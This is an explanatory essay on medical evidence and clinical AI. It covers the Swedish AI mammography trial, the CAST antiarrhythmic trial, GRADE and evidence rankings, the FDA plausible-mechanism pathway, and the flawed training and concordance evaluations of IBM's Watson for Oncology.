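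Doctors also ignore advice that does reach them. Sutton and colleagues describe "alert fatigue", in which doctors see so many unimportant warnings that they start dismissing all warnings. Others distrust the software or find that it interrupts their work. In Garg's review, systems that prompted doctors automatically improved performance in 73% of trials, compared with 47% for systems that doctors had to open themselves. However, automatic prompts can also cause alert fatigue.

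A correct diagnosis helps only if it changes what happens next. One program in the review identified blocked bowels in an hour, while the usual x-ray method took 16. The faster diagnosis doesn't help the patient if the operation would have waited until morning anyway. Programs in the review tended to succeed on problems where staff could act at once and see the result within weeks. In one trial, 23% of nursing home residents were incontinent with the software, compared with 69% without it.

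Garg and colleagues suggested that it may be reasonable at first to require only evidence that a system improves clinicians' performance. Medical knowledge changes too fast to repeat a large trial after every update. This approach is sensible when earlier trials have shown that the recommended care works, as they have for many vaccines. It is much riskier when the recommendation rests on expert opinion alone, because then neither the system's developers nor the people running the trial have checked whether the advice helps patients.

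### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening avoids several of these problems. The software receives the image directly, so nobody has to type in findings. Radiologists already read every image, and national screening programs are large enough for a trial to count cancers.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group without AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and one radiologist read those with scores up to 9, while two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on the riskier images. This cut the number of readings by 44%.

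The researchers mainly wanted to know whether fewer readings would mean more missed cancers, so they counted interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
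| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but the difference in interval cancers was not (p = 0.41). The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more, and they narrowly did. The trial therefore showed that AI could replace many second readings without a large increase in missed cancers, but not that AI reduced the number missed.

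The software was Transpara 1.7.0, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists under the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical in *510(k) Premarket Notification*, its public database of device submissions. Innolitics, which publishes analyses of these submissions, quotes the company's description of the training images as "biopsy-proven examples of breast cancer", benign abnormalities and normal tissue. Innolitics infers that the labels for images without cancer came from negative biopsies or from follow-up that found no disease. Transpara therefore learned from firmer evidence than radiologists' opinions, which may help explain why it could add to what radiologists see. The trial cannot confirm this, because it did not include a version trained on radiologists' readings. The company's FDA submission reported only how the software performed by itself, not its effect on radiologists and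 patients, which the Swedish trial measured.

Sensitivity rises whether screening finds harmful cancers earlier or finds cancers that would never have caused harm, so the gain alone does not show that women benefited. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. If all 76 of the extra cancers found at screening would otherwise have surfaced before the next round, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76, but they fell by 11. Some of the remaining cancers would probably have appeared later, and finding them early may have spared those women harsher treatment. Others might never have caused any harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need.

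Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had spread into surrounding tissue, which makes it less likely that all 76 were harmless. But a biopsy can confirm only that a cancer is present, not whether it would have shortened the woman's life. Finding that out would require comparing deaths in both groups over many more years.

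## The heart rhythm drug trial and the ranking of medical evidence

In the 1980s, doctors often gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats. Survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs suppressed those beats, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. But a randomized trial found that two of the drugs more than doubled patients' risk of death.

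### What the experts believed

The extra beats start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers, before the normal signal arrives. In *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) set out the evidence that these beats are a warning sign. Irregular ventricular rhythms predicted death from heart disease even after researchers accounted for how weakly the heart pumped.

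The evidence that the drugs suppressed the extra beats was also good. *Effect of Flecainide in Idiopathic Premature Ventricular Contractions and the Induced Cardiomyopathy* describes a 1983 study in which one injection of flecainide stopped every extra beat in all 35 patients for 1 to 24 hours.

*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* cites safety data from 1980 and 1985 that linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease. But nobody had compared death rates with and without the drugs in a large group of heart attack survivors.

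### The trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first tried each patient on encainide, flecainide or moricizine and checked the effect with a portable heart monitor. By March 1989, 2,309 people had entered this phase, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only those 1,727 entered the main comparison, in which researchers randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo.

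Everyone in the comparison had therefore already responded to a drug. If the patients taking it died more often, the mistake had to be in the last step of the reasoning, that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths.

The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide parts of the trial in 1989, after following patients for an average of 10 months. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* gives the final counts for those two drugs.

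| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is one extra death for about every 21 people treated. If the drugs had no effect, the deaths would split this unevenly by chance less than once in 5,000 trials. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, called the result especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of dying from an irregular rhythm. A follow-up trial of moricizine also ended early, with more deaths among the patients taking it.

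The extra beats were a proxy for the risk of death. A damaged heart can produce both extra beats and fatal rhythms, so suppressing the beats may not make the fatal rhythms less likely. The drugs also slow the electrical signal through the heart, which may let the signal circle around scarred muscle and start a fatal rhythm. But the final report described the cause of the extra deaths as unknown.

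Doctors were unlikely to notice the harm in their own practice. A doctor with 20 such patients would lose one or two of them in ten months on the drugs, compared with an average of 0.7 without them. There were few warning signs, because fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were no more common with the drugs than with placebo, and heart monitor readings suggested that the treatment was working.

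### Evidence-based medicine

In 1992 a group led by Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University in Canada published *Evidence-Based Medicine* in the journal JAMA. They argued that doctors should rely less on intuition, unsystematic experience and reasoning about how the body works, and more on clinical research. They described a junior doctor whose patient has had a first seizure and wants to know the risk of another. Traditionally, the doctor would ask a senior colleague, who would say the risk is high. In the new approach, the doctor searches the literature and finds that the risk of another within a year is 43% to 51%.

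That figure came from following patients over time, which is the right method for a question about risk. Practitioners of evidence-based medicine adopted a ranking of study types for questions about whether a treatment works. A Canadian task force had published an early version in 1979. Later versions usually put systematic reviews of randomized trials at the top, followed by single trials, observational studies (which record what happens without assigning treatments), reports on small groups of patients, and finally expert opinion. The Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine in Oxford put reasoning from physiology in the same bottom level as expert opinion, and the case for the heart drugs had rested on both.

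Randomized trials rank above observational studies because random assignment guards against confounding, which a larger number of records does not.

### Hormone therapy

In 1991 the Nurses' Health Study reported on 48,470 American women past menopause. Serious coronary heart disease was 44% less common among those taking estrogen than among those who had never taken it, after adjustment for age and other risk factors. Many doctors began to recommend hormones to protect the heart.

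The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women to estrogen plus progestin or to a placebo. In 2002 its researchers reported that coronary heart disease was 29% more common among the women taking hormones. For every 10,000 women taking them for a year, there were about seven more cases of heart disease, eight more strokes and eight more breast cancers, but five fewer hip fractures.

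Hormones looked protective in the nurses' records because the women who chose them tended to be healthier and better off than those who did not, not because the records were false. This is the reverse of confounding by indication, in which the treated patients are sicker.

The method of comparison also mattered. Many of the women counted as current users had already taken hormones for years, and women who had a heart attack soon after starting could drop out of that group. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalyzed the nurses' records as if they came from a trial, comparing women who had just started hormones with similar women who had not. The apparent protection almost disappeared. Women who started hormones had a 4% lower risk of heart disease over the whole period and a 42% higher risk in the first two years, and both figures were compatible with no effect. Much of the original error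 therefore came from the analysis and could be corrected using the same records.

The trial also had limits. Its participants were 63 on average, and many had reached menopause a decade or more earlier. Partly for this reason, the FDA began removing its most prominent warnings about heart disease from hormone products in November 2025.

### GRADE, and what experts can contribute

Most major guideline groups now use a more flexible system called GRADE. Reviewers consider all the evidence for an effect and rate their confidence in it as high, moderate, low or very low, instead of ranking single studies by type. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies have flawed methods, disagree with each other or include too few people, or if unpublished results seem to be missing. They also lower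 it for "indirectness", meaning the studies covered different patients, treatments or results from the ones in question. They can raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if higher doses have larger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect.

Under these rules, the early studies of the heart drugs would have received a lower rating for indirectness, because they measured extra beats and not deaths. The nurses' records would have kept their low rating, because a 44% reduction in risk just misses the usual threshold for a large effect, which is a risk at least halved or doubled. A low rating means that the true effect may be very different from the estimate, and in this case it turned out to be very different.

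GRADE has no level for expert opinion. In *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines* (2019), Holger Schünemann and colleagues argued that an expert's opinion is a judgment about evidence, but that experts may also have evidence of their own. For example, a doctor who says "I would use this drug" is giving an opinion, but one who adds "I have used it in 12 patients and nine recovered" is also giving evidence, though weak. They recommended that guideline panels collect such observations systematically, so that others can pool and question them.

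A clinician might fairly object that good judgment draws on details that nobody can reduce to a count, but this gives a panel no way to tell good judgment from confident error. A stronger objection is that experts' observations can be wrong too. The Leeds researchers asked clinicians for similar evidence, estimates of how often a symptom occurs in a disease, and their program did worse with those estimates than with patient records. People tend to remember unusual patients, and doctors often never learn what happened to the others. A written record made at the time avoids the first problem and part of the second.

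### Critics of randomized trials

The philosopher John Worrall has argued that randomization guarantees less than its supporters often suggest. People differ in countless ways that could affect their health, and in any single trial some of these differences will be unevenly split between the groups by chance. Randomization balances the groups only on average, over many repetitions of the trial.

Statisticians such as Stephen Senn reply that a trial does not need perfect balance, because the margin of error already allows for chance differences. If 30% of the patients in CAST had some hidden weakness, chance would typically make that share differ by about 2.4 percentage points between two groups of 750. If 8% of the weaker patients died and 2% of the others, this imbalance would change the death rate by about 0.14 points, far less than the actual difference of 4.8 points. Worrall is right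 that randomization does not guarantee balanced groups, but a large enough difference in results can make imbalance an implausible explanation.

Nancy Cartwright, also a philosopher, accepts that a well-run trial can prove that a treatment worked in the people who took part, but argues that this proof does not extend to anyone else. To apply a result in a new setting, a doctor needs to know what made the treatment work and whether those conditions are present there. She developed the point with the economist Angus Deaton in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), which also stresses that a trial measures an average. A drug that saves ten people in every hundred and kills five saves a net five lives per hundred, but that average does not show which patients should avoid the drug.

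CAST illustrates the difficulty. Its participants were 61 years old on average and 18% were women, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* notes that only 19% had had a procedure to open a blocked artery and another 19% had had a bypass. Guidelines nevertheless extended the warning against flecainide to people with thickened hearts and other conditions the trial did not cover. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* calls this a major error of interpretation.

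There is little direct evidence that flecainide is safe for these other patients. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes a comparison of 236 people who took it for rhythm problems starting above the ventricles with 154 patients from a research clinic. Survival over six years did not differ significantly, but the comparison was not randomized, and the groups were too small to rule out a substantial increase in deaths.

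Defenders of trials reply that all evidence, including a specialist's experience, has to be applied to people other than those it came from. GRADE already lowers its ratings for indirectness, such as when the people studied differ from those being treated. This is a fair defense of trials against other kinds of evidence, but it does not help a doctor decide whether a particular patient is too different from the participants for the results to apply.

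The best argument for mechanistic reasoning is that it helps doctors judge whether a trial's result applies to other patients. If flecainide killed heart attack survivors by disturbing signals around scarred heart muscle, a patient without scars may be able to take it safely. Doctors can't settle that from the number of deaths alone, because they also need to know why those patients died. In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a cause usually requires both evidence that it makes a difference and evidence of how it does so.

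*Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, a defense of a later version of this view, lists several objections. Scientists often know only part of a mechanism, what happens in a laboratory may not happen in patients, and mechanisms can behave paradoxically. A drug for irregular heartbeats that causes fatal irregular rhythms is a clear example of the last problem. But Russo and Williamson ask for evidence about mechanisms in addition to trials. The heart drugs would also have failed their test, since nobody had shown that the drugs reduced deaths.

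### The "plausible mechanism" pathway

Some treatments cannot be tested in an ordinary trial because only one person, or a handful of people, could ever take them. In November 2025, two FDA leaders proposed a way to approve such treatments (Prasad and Makary, 2025, *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway*). Their example was a baby known as K.J., who was born without a working version of a liver enzyme that helps remove ammonia from the blood. Doctors gave him a gene-editing treatment designed for his mutation. One disease with 150 different mutations may need 150 different therapies, according to a quotation in Pharmaceutical Executive (2025).

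Ropes & Gray (2025), a law firm, reported that the proposal had five conditions. The heart drugs would have met some of them.

| Condition | Heart drugs before CAST | Baby K.J.'s treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A specific abnormality causes the disease | Extra beats predicted death, but nobody had shown that they caused it | A mutation disabled the enzyme |
| The treatment acts on the abnormality or its cause | Yes, on the beats | Yes, on the mutation |
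| Doctors know what happens without treatment | Yes, most patients survived | Yes, severe cases are often fatal in infancy |
| Tests confirm that it reached its target | Yes, using heart monitors | Only indirectly, because doctors did not biopsy his liver |
| Patients improve | Unknown, until the trial found more deaths | He could eat more protein and needed less medication |

The first condition makes the largest difference. A mutation that disables an enzyme is known to cause the disease, while the extra beats were only associated with death. *Do the math*, which welcomes the FDA's approach, similarly distinguishes a plausible biological story from evidence that a treatment caused a result.

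The size of the effect matters as well. If 90% of untreated infants died within a year, the chance that five in a row would survive without effective treatment would be one in 100,000. If half died, it would be one in 32. In CAST, the chance that any five patients taking encainide or flecainide would all survive ten months was about 65%, so a doctor could have seen all five survive on a drug that was killing others.

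These calculations assume that, without treatment, the infants would have fared as earlier infants did. That may be false if general care has improved, so ISPE (2026), a society of epidemiologists who study drugs, asked the FDA to specify contemporary data on untreated patients.

In February 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on treatments for extremely rare diseases for which randomized trials are not feasible (AABB, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies*, 2026). According to *From prophylactic mRNA vaccines against viral infections to therapeutic applications*, a developer may be able to rely on one adequate and well-controlled study and confirmatory evidence, such as the known course of the disease.

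Some critics worry that the draft will be applied too widely, while others say it would exclude too many diseases. In Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe support the approach for treatments that suit one or a few patients. They worry that it will spread, because Prasad and Makary had mentioned common diseases and another senior official said that the FDA would not limit it to extremely rare ones. Patient groups quoted by Friends of Cancer Research say that many rare diseases would not qualify because doctors have not documented well enough what happens without treatment.

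Fernandez Lynch and Joffe's concern seems more serious for patients' safety. Heart attacks are common, a trial of the heart drugs was feasible, and only the trial revealed the deaths. Arnold & Porter (2026), another law firm, reports that the FDA also plans to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence by default, even for common diseases. *From Signal to Certainty* argues that single trials have worked in cancer because some drugs work by a well-understood mechanism and have large effects on well-tested measures. Treatments for chronic lung disease rarely meet those criteria.

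In October 2026 the FDA added a second draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026). It would let a company define in advance which parts of a gene-editing treatment can change. The company could then add versions for new mutations using existing clinical evidence and laboratory tests, sometimes without another trial. MichBio's *One BLA, Multiple Variants* (2026) notes that developers would still have to check each version for unintended edits, and that laboratory findings may not predict how patients fare.

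Both documents are non-binding drafts, and the comment period for the second closed on November 27, 2026. Makary is no longer commissioner, but the agency's interest has continued under acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas. In FDA's *Delivering Answers and Hope for Rare Disease Families* (2026), Diamantas describes a wider plan to match evidence requirements to each rare disease.

### Where hypothetical cases belong in the ranking

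The ranking suggests a simple argument against training AI on hypothetical cases. An invented patient has no outcome, so only an expert's opinion supports the answer. Expert opinion ranks last, and writing more cases would only repeat it.

A cardiologist writing hypothetical cases in 1986 might well have described 100 heart attack survivors with frequent extra beats and marked encainide or flecainide for each. A model trained on those cases would have learned to recommend drugs that killed about one extra patient in 21. In 1990 the same cardiologist could have marked "no drug" for the same 100 patients, based on the result of a randomized trial. Under the argument, both sets would rank the same because both contain invented patients and answers from the same expert. That is wrong because the ranking should depend on the evidence behind each answer.

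The 1990 cases could be no stronger than CAST itself. Writing 10,000 of them instead of 100 might help a model learn to apply the result, but the evidence would still come from the same 1,498 patients. Some cases would go beyond the trial. If the cardiologist invented a patient with a thickened heart and no previous heart attack, the answer would depend partly on a judgment about whether the trial applied. The quality of the answers can therefore vary widely within one set of cases.

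Supervised fine-tuning treats all of these answers alike unless the developer weights them differently. Developers could ask experts to record the study or observations behind each answer and how confident they are that that evidence applies, much as Schünemann and colleagues ask of guideline panels. Developers could then give well-supported answers more weight and find answers to correct when a new trial contradicts them. The same record would help with doctors' rubrics, which can also combine trial results with personal judgment.

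Some answers also depend on what patients value. A trial can estimate how many extra cases of heart disease hormone therapy causes, but a woman with severe hot flashes has to decide whether relief is worth that risk. GRADE separates that question from how certain the evidence is, and people's judgments are the right source for answering it.

Observed outcomes do not always deserve a high rank either. In 2003, an expert who had read the Women's Health Initiative results could have written a few hundred hypothetical cases that taught a model not to recommend hormones to protect the heart. A model trained to compare hormone users with non-users in the records of the 48,470 nurses could have learned to recommend hormones for that purpose.

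## Watson for Oncology: cancer advice learned from invented patients

Watson for Oncology was a program that recommended treatments for individual cancer patients. IBM built it on Watson, the computer system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In 2012, IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSK), a leading cancer hospital in New York, agreed that MSK's doctors would train the program. IBM began selling it in Asia a few years later, and by IBM's count, 230 hospitals were using it by mid-2018.

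Much of what outsiders know about the program's faults comes from STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), a news report on internal IBM slides. According to the slides, customers and IBM's own medical specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". The slides attributed these largely to the program's training by MSK doctors and IBM engineers on a small number of hypothetical patients.

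### How the program reached a recommendation

A doctor or nurse entered the patient's details, such as the stage of the cancer and any other illnesses. The program then listed treatments in green if recommended, orange if worth considering and red if not recommended, and displayed relevant journal articles. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 STAT investigation republished by Scientific American, found that the recommendations came from the training by MSK's doctors, not from these articles. The software searched the literature separately for support.

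Watson's recommendations could conflict with the studies it displayed to support them. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, sometimes saw Watson recommend a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, while displaying a study of patients whose cancer had. Watson could not explain why it had chosen the drug.

According to *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019), MSK trained the breast cancer version on more than 550 test cases. Watson proposed treatments for the cases, MSK specialists scored its proposals, and the program learned from their feedback. A green label marked the approach MSK preferred. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues,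 2021) reports that each case could draw on 270 attributes, including family history, organ function and earlier treatment, and calls the training cases the program's source of ground truth.

STAT's reporters watched five IBM engineers and three MSK oncologists hold a training session on bladder cancer. The doctors had to decide what Watson should recommend when a cancer persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients and, in his experience, did not help them live longer. Another option was more chemotherapy combined with radiation. Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist, said they did not have a randomized trial for every decision, but they still had to choose a color. A green label looked the same whether it was based on one surgeon's experience or a large trial.

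Andrew Seidman, one of MSK's lead trainers, defended this to STAT. He called the hospital's bias "very unapologetic", because vast experience was the next best thing to randomized trials. Most rankings of medical evidence put expert opinion much lower than second. But doctors have to treat patients whom no trial has covered, and an MSK specialist may well know more about a rare cancer than a doctor who has seen two cases of it.

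### The internal slides

Andrew Norden, an oncologist and IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, presented the slides in June and July 2017, shortly before he left the company. They listed the number of training cases for eight cancers, from 635 for lung cancer to 106 for ovarian cancer. IBM had set these numbers "without statistical input". One or two doctors had supplied the recommendations for each type of cancer. According to the slides, some of MSK's recommendations also departed from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), which American oncologists often consult, and the program was slow to reflect new research.

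One slide described a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab (Avastin). The drug carried a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, that it could cause fatal bleeding and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding.

MSK said it believed this recommendation arose during IBM's testing and that no real patient received it. If so, the testing worked as intended by exposing a dangerous error. The documents do not mention harm to any patient, but the slides described several unsafe recommendations, some of them found by customers, and doctors were already using the product.

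Some hospitals also had little ability to catch such an error. UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia had no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time, according to a manager at the hospital's majority owner. He considered this a great benefit because generalists with little or no cancer training had previously treated these patients. He may have been right, but that depended on whether Watson's advice was good.

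### What IBM said about its data

IBM described the training differently. In 2018 John Kelly, a senior vice president, said Watson "has ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results". According to a product page dated February 2017, the program compared patients with "thousands of historical cases". IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, said in September 2017 that companies must be transparent about the data behind such systems.

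The original plan was for the system to include a database of real MSK patients with their identities removed, according to eWeek's *IBM Watson to Aid Sloan-Kettering With Cancer Research*. In 2017, Seidman told a conference in Chicago that some training cases were real and others were "composite or made-up", according to The ASCO Post's *Computer-Based Support May Allow Physicians to Spend More Time on Human Aspects*. The bladder cancer team also planned to use real MSK cases in later sessions. The training set may therefore have included both real and invented cases, although the slides called the cases synthetic.

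Kelly's description also mentioned results, so even a training set made up entirely of real patients would not have matched it. STAT's 2017 investigation found that Watson's training did not cover whether patients lived or died. The target answer was the treatment the doctors preferred, whether the patient was real or invented.

### The argument that records go out of date

MSK told STAT that the team first trained Watson on historical patient cases in 2014, while the program was still in development. IBM then decided that hypothetical cases, designed to represent groups of actual MSK patients, would work better. The hospital said standards of care were changing so fast that historical cases did not necessarily reflect the newest ones. It added that hypothetical cases allowed Watson to offer a range of treatments, while a patient's record shows only how MSK treated that one person.

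The first reason has good support. Mark Kris, MSK's lead trainer, said that one conference presentation had changed the treatment guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer within a week. No hospital's records could show the new treatment by then, and evidence on survival takes far longer. McNamara and colleagues used a database of 14,917 breast cancer patients that reported three-year survival. Its records ended in May 2018, so only women who had started treatment by May 2015 could have been followed for three full years.

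Hypothetical cases also go out of date. Kris admitted that updating Watson had "been a struggle", because someone had to add the new literature and new cases. Experts can rewrite an answer as soon as a guideline changes, but they have to find every case the change affects. This is feasible with several hundred cases per cancer, but the slides suggest that the updates still came too slowly.

MSK's argument is also a better reason for replacing old treatment decisions than for inventing patients. The hospital could have taken a real patient's record from 2010 and asked its doctors what they would prescribe now. The doctors could have marked two or three acceptable treatments for the same patient, which would have addressed MSK's second reason. The cases would have kept the mix of ages, other illnesses and missing information found in real records. Doctors would still have needed to invent some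 patients, because records contain few people with unusual combinations of problems.

Old records remain useful for comparing treatments that doctors still use. If some patients in 2010 received drug A and others received drug B, the arrival of drug C does not invalidate a well-designed comparison of their survival, but that comparison cannot show whether C is better than either. It can also still be confounded, because cancer doctors rarely assign treatments at random.

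Records were also difficult to use. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent more than three years and $60 million on a separate Watson project before shelving it. Lynda Chin, who led it, said that abbreviations, errors and differing writing styles made records much harder for a machine to read than anyone had expected. She also thought that even 10,000 lung cancer patients would be too few to show which kinds of patient respond to which treatment. MSK returned to its records in November 2017, when it hired the data company Cota to help analyze them in a deal that also gave MSK a share of the company.

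### What agreement with doctors measures

IBM's main evidence for Watson was concordance, meaning how often its recommendations matched those of a group of doctors. In a typical study, researchers entered the cases of a hospital's past patients into Watson and compared its advice with the doctors' decisions.

Concordance measures how often a program agrees with doctors, which doesn't show whether its advice helps patients. In the made-up example of two treatments, experts preferred A although five more patients in every hundred survived on B. A program that always recommended A would have 100% concordance with those experts, while one that always recommended B would have zero. Concordance is especially weak evidence of benefit when the program learned from expert answers, because doctors at both hospitals may have read the same guidelines and share the same mistakes.

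The best-known study took place at Manipal Hospital in Bengaluru, India. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson's advice on 638 breast cancers with the decisions of the hospital's tumor board, a panel of specialists, and reported 93% agreement. Norden co-wrote the paper, as did Edward Shortliffe, who had built MYCIN four decades earlier.

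*Journal Review* (Coiera, 2018), a critique of the study, showed how much the concordance figure depended on the method. Watson's green recommendation matched the board's original decision in 46% of cases. Counting the orange options as matches too raised this to 73%. The board then reviewed again the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, without knowing Watson's recommendations, and concordance rose to 93%.

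The second look had a sensible reason behind it, because the board had made its decisions between 2014 and 2016, while Watson gave all its advice in 2016, when newer treatments were available. But the board reconsidered only the cases on which it had disagreed with Watson. As Coiera pointed out, this meant the second look could only raise the agreement rate or leave it unchanged.

This effect could be large. Suppose the board judged only the disputed 27% of cases afresh and agreed with Watson at the same 73% rate as before. Concordance would rise to 93% (73% plus 73% of 27%). If the board had judged every case afresh, concordance would have stayed at 73%. The assumption is extreme, because doctors usually repeat most of their decisions. New treatments probably explain part of the rise, but the size of that part cannot be determined from the study. Yet in *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer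 Care*, a 2016 IBM article on early results, the company's deputy chief health officer took the rise as proof that Watson had kept up with the science.

The same article reported only 45% concordance for metastatic breast cancer, but said "Watson wasn't wrong". On this view, doctors had overridden good advice because of patients' individual circumstances. That may have been true, but IBM was then counting high agreement as a success without counting low agreement as a failure. According to Fierce Biotech's *Study*, Norden said both that the study was not designed to show whether Watson or the doctors were right and that it validated the system as useful.

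Six months later, he was harsher in his slides. He wrote that IBM had set up its concordance studies "in a way that makes negative findings unlikely" and that serious customers would want evidence of better care. He also warned that a rigorous study could be "embarrassing at best" now that the product was on sale.

### Results in other hospitals

Watson's agreement with doctors varied widely. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) covers stomach cancer in Qingdao, China. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* covers a hospital in Shanghai. McNamara and colleagues tested breast cancer specialists in New Jersey, and STAT's 2017 investigation reported an unpublished Danish result.

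| Hospital | Cancer | Cases | Reported concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengaluru, India | Breast | 638 | 73%, then 93% after the second look |
| Shanghai, China | Colon and rectum | 250 | 91% |
| New Jersey, US | Breast | 88 patients, 223 reviews | 88% |
| Qingdao, China | Stomach | 235 | 54.5% |
| Copenhagen, Denmark | Various | 31 | About 33% |

The Danish test was very small, but the oncologists dropped the project because of it. They thought Watson relied too heavily on American studies. In Qingdao, about half of the disagreements arose because doctors often prescribed S-1 with oxaliplatin, a regimen adopted from Japanese practice that Watson did not offer. If Watson had offered it, concordance would have risen from 54.5% to 77.9%.

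Tian and colleagues also found that patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. The difference remained after they adjusted for cancer stage, and they took it as support for Watson. However, they also cited research finding that S-1 with oxaliplatin worked about as well as the similar regimen Watson did offer. If so, about half of the mismatches should have had little effect on survival. Much of the gap more likely arose because doctors departed from standard treatment for patients who were harder to treat. None of the patients had been treated on Watson's advice, so the comparison cannot show how following it would have affected survival.

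The New Jersey study also tested whether Watson changed doctors' minds. Oncologists who did not specialize in breast cancer chose a green or orange treatment in 75.5% of cases on their own and in 95.3% after seeing Watson's advice. The specialists' rate barely changed, from 89.7% to 88.5%. McNamara and colleagues concluded that the program had improved the non-specialists' decisions. But they measured improvement by Watson's own colors, the same weakness as in many of the trials that Garg and colleagues reviewed. The study does show that Watson strongly influenced the non-specialists, who were the least able to spot its mistakes.

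Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok ran a better test. Like the judges in the MYCIN study, a panel of oncologists rated treatments without knowing whether they came from doctors or the computer. Suwanvecho and colleagues reported 313 comparisons. In 166 of them, Watson and the doctors chose the same treatment, so no rating was needed. In the rest, the panel rejected only Watson's treatment 47 times, only the doctors' 19 times and both 28 times. Across all 313 comparisons, it found Watson's treatment unacceptable in 24% and the doctors' in 15%.

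IBM paid for this study and employed several of its authors, which makes the unfavorable result more credible. But the panel judged treatments by whether they followed the hospital's own practice, which gave the hospital's doctors an advantage. In one comparison, the panel rejected a Watson recommendation that included bevacizumab because of the risk of bleeding and the cost. In another, it accepted the same combination of drugs and rejected the doctors' choice.

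### Which cause was responsible?

The slides don't establish that invented patients caused Watson's errors, because its training also relied on few cases, few doctors and one hospital's habits, and its makers updated it slowly. No published study compared two versions of Watson that differed in only one of these respects.

The evidence is clearest for local habits. For *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool* (2018), Keikes, Medlock and colleagues invented 190 patients who had just had surgery for colon cancer, and asked Watson whether each needed chemotherapy. In 36% of cases, Watson recommended chemotherapy that Dutch guidelines advised against, and in another 51% it suggested considering it. The researchers found no such conflicts when they compared the same answers with the American NCCN guidelines, so the difference between the guidelines must explain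 the conflicts.

This shows why Watson disagreed with Dutch guidelines, but not which country's guidelines were better for patients. It does not explain the bevacizumab recommendation, which contradicted an American warning. It also covers only one decision in one cancer, so it does not refute the claim in the slides that Watson departed from American guidelines elsewhere.

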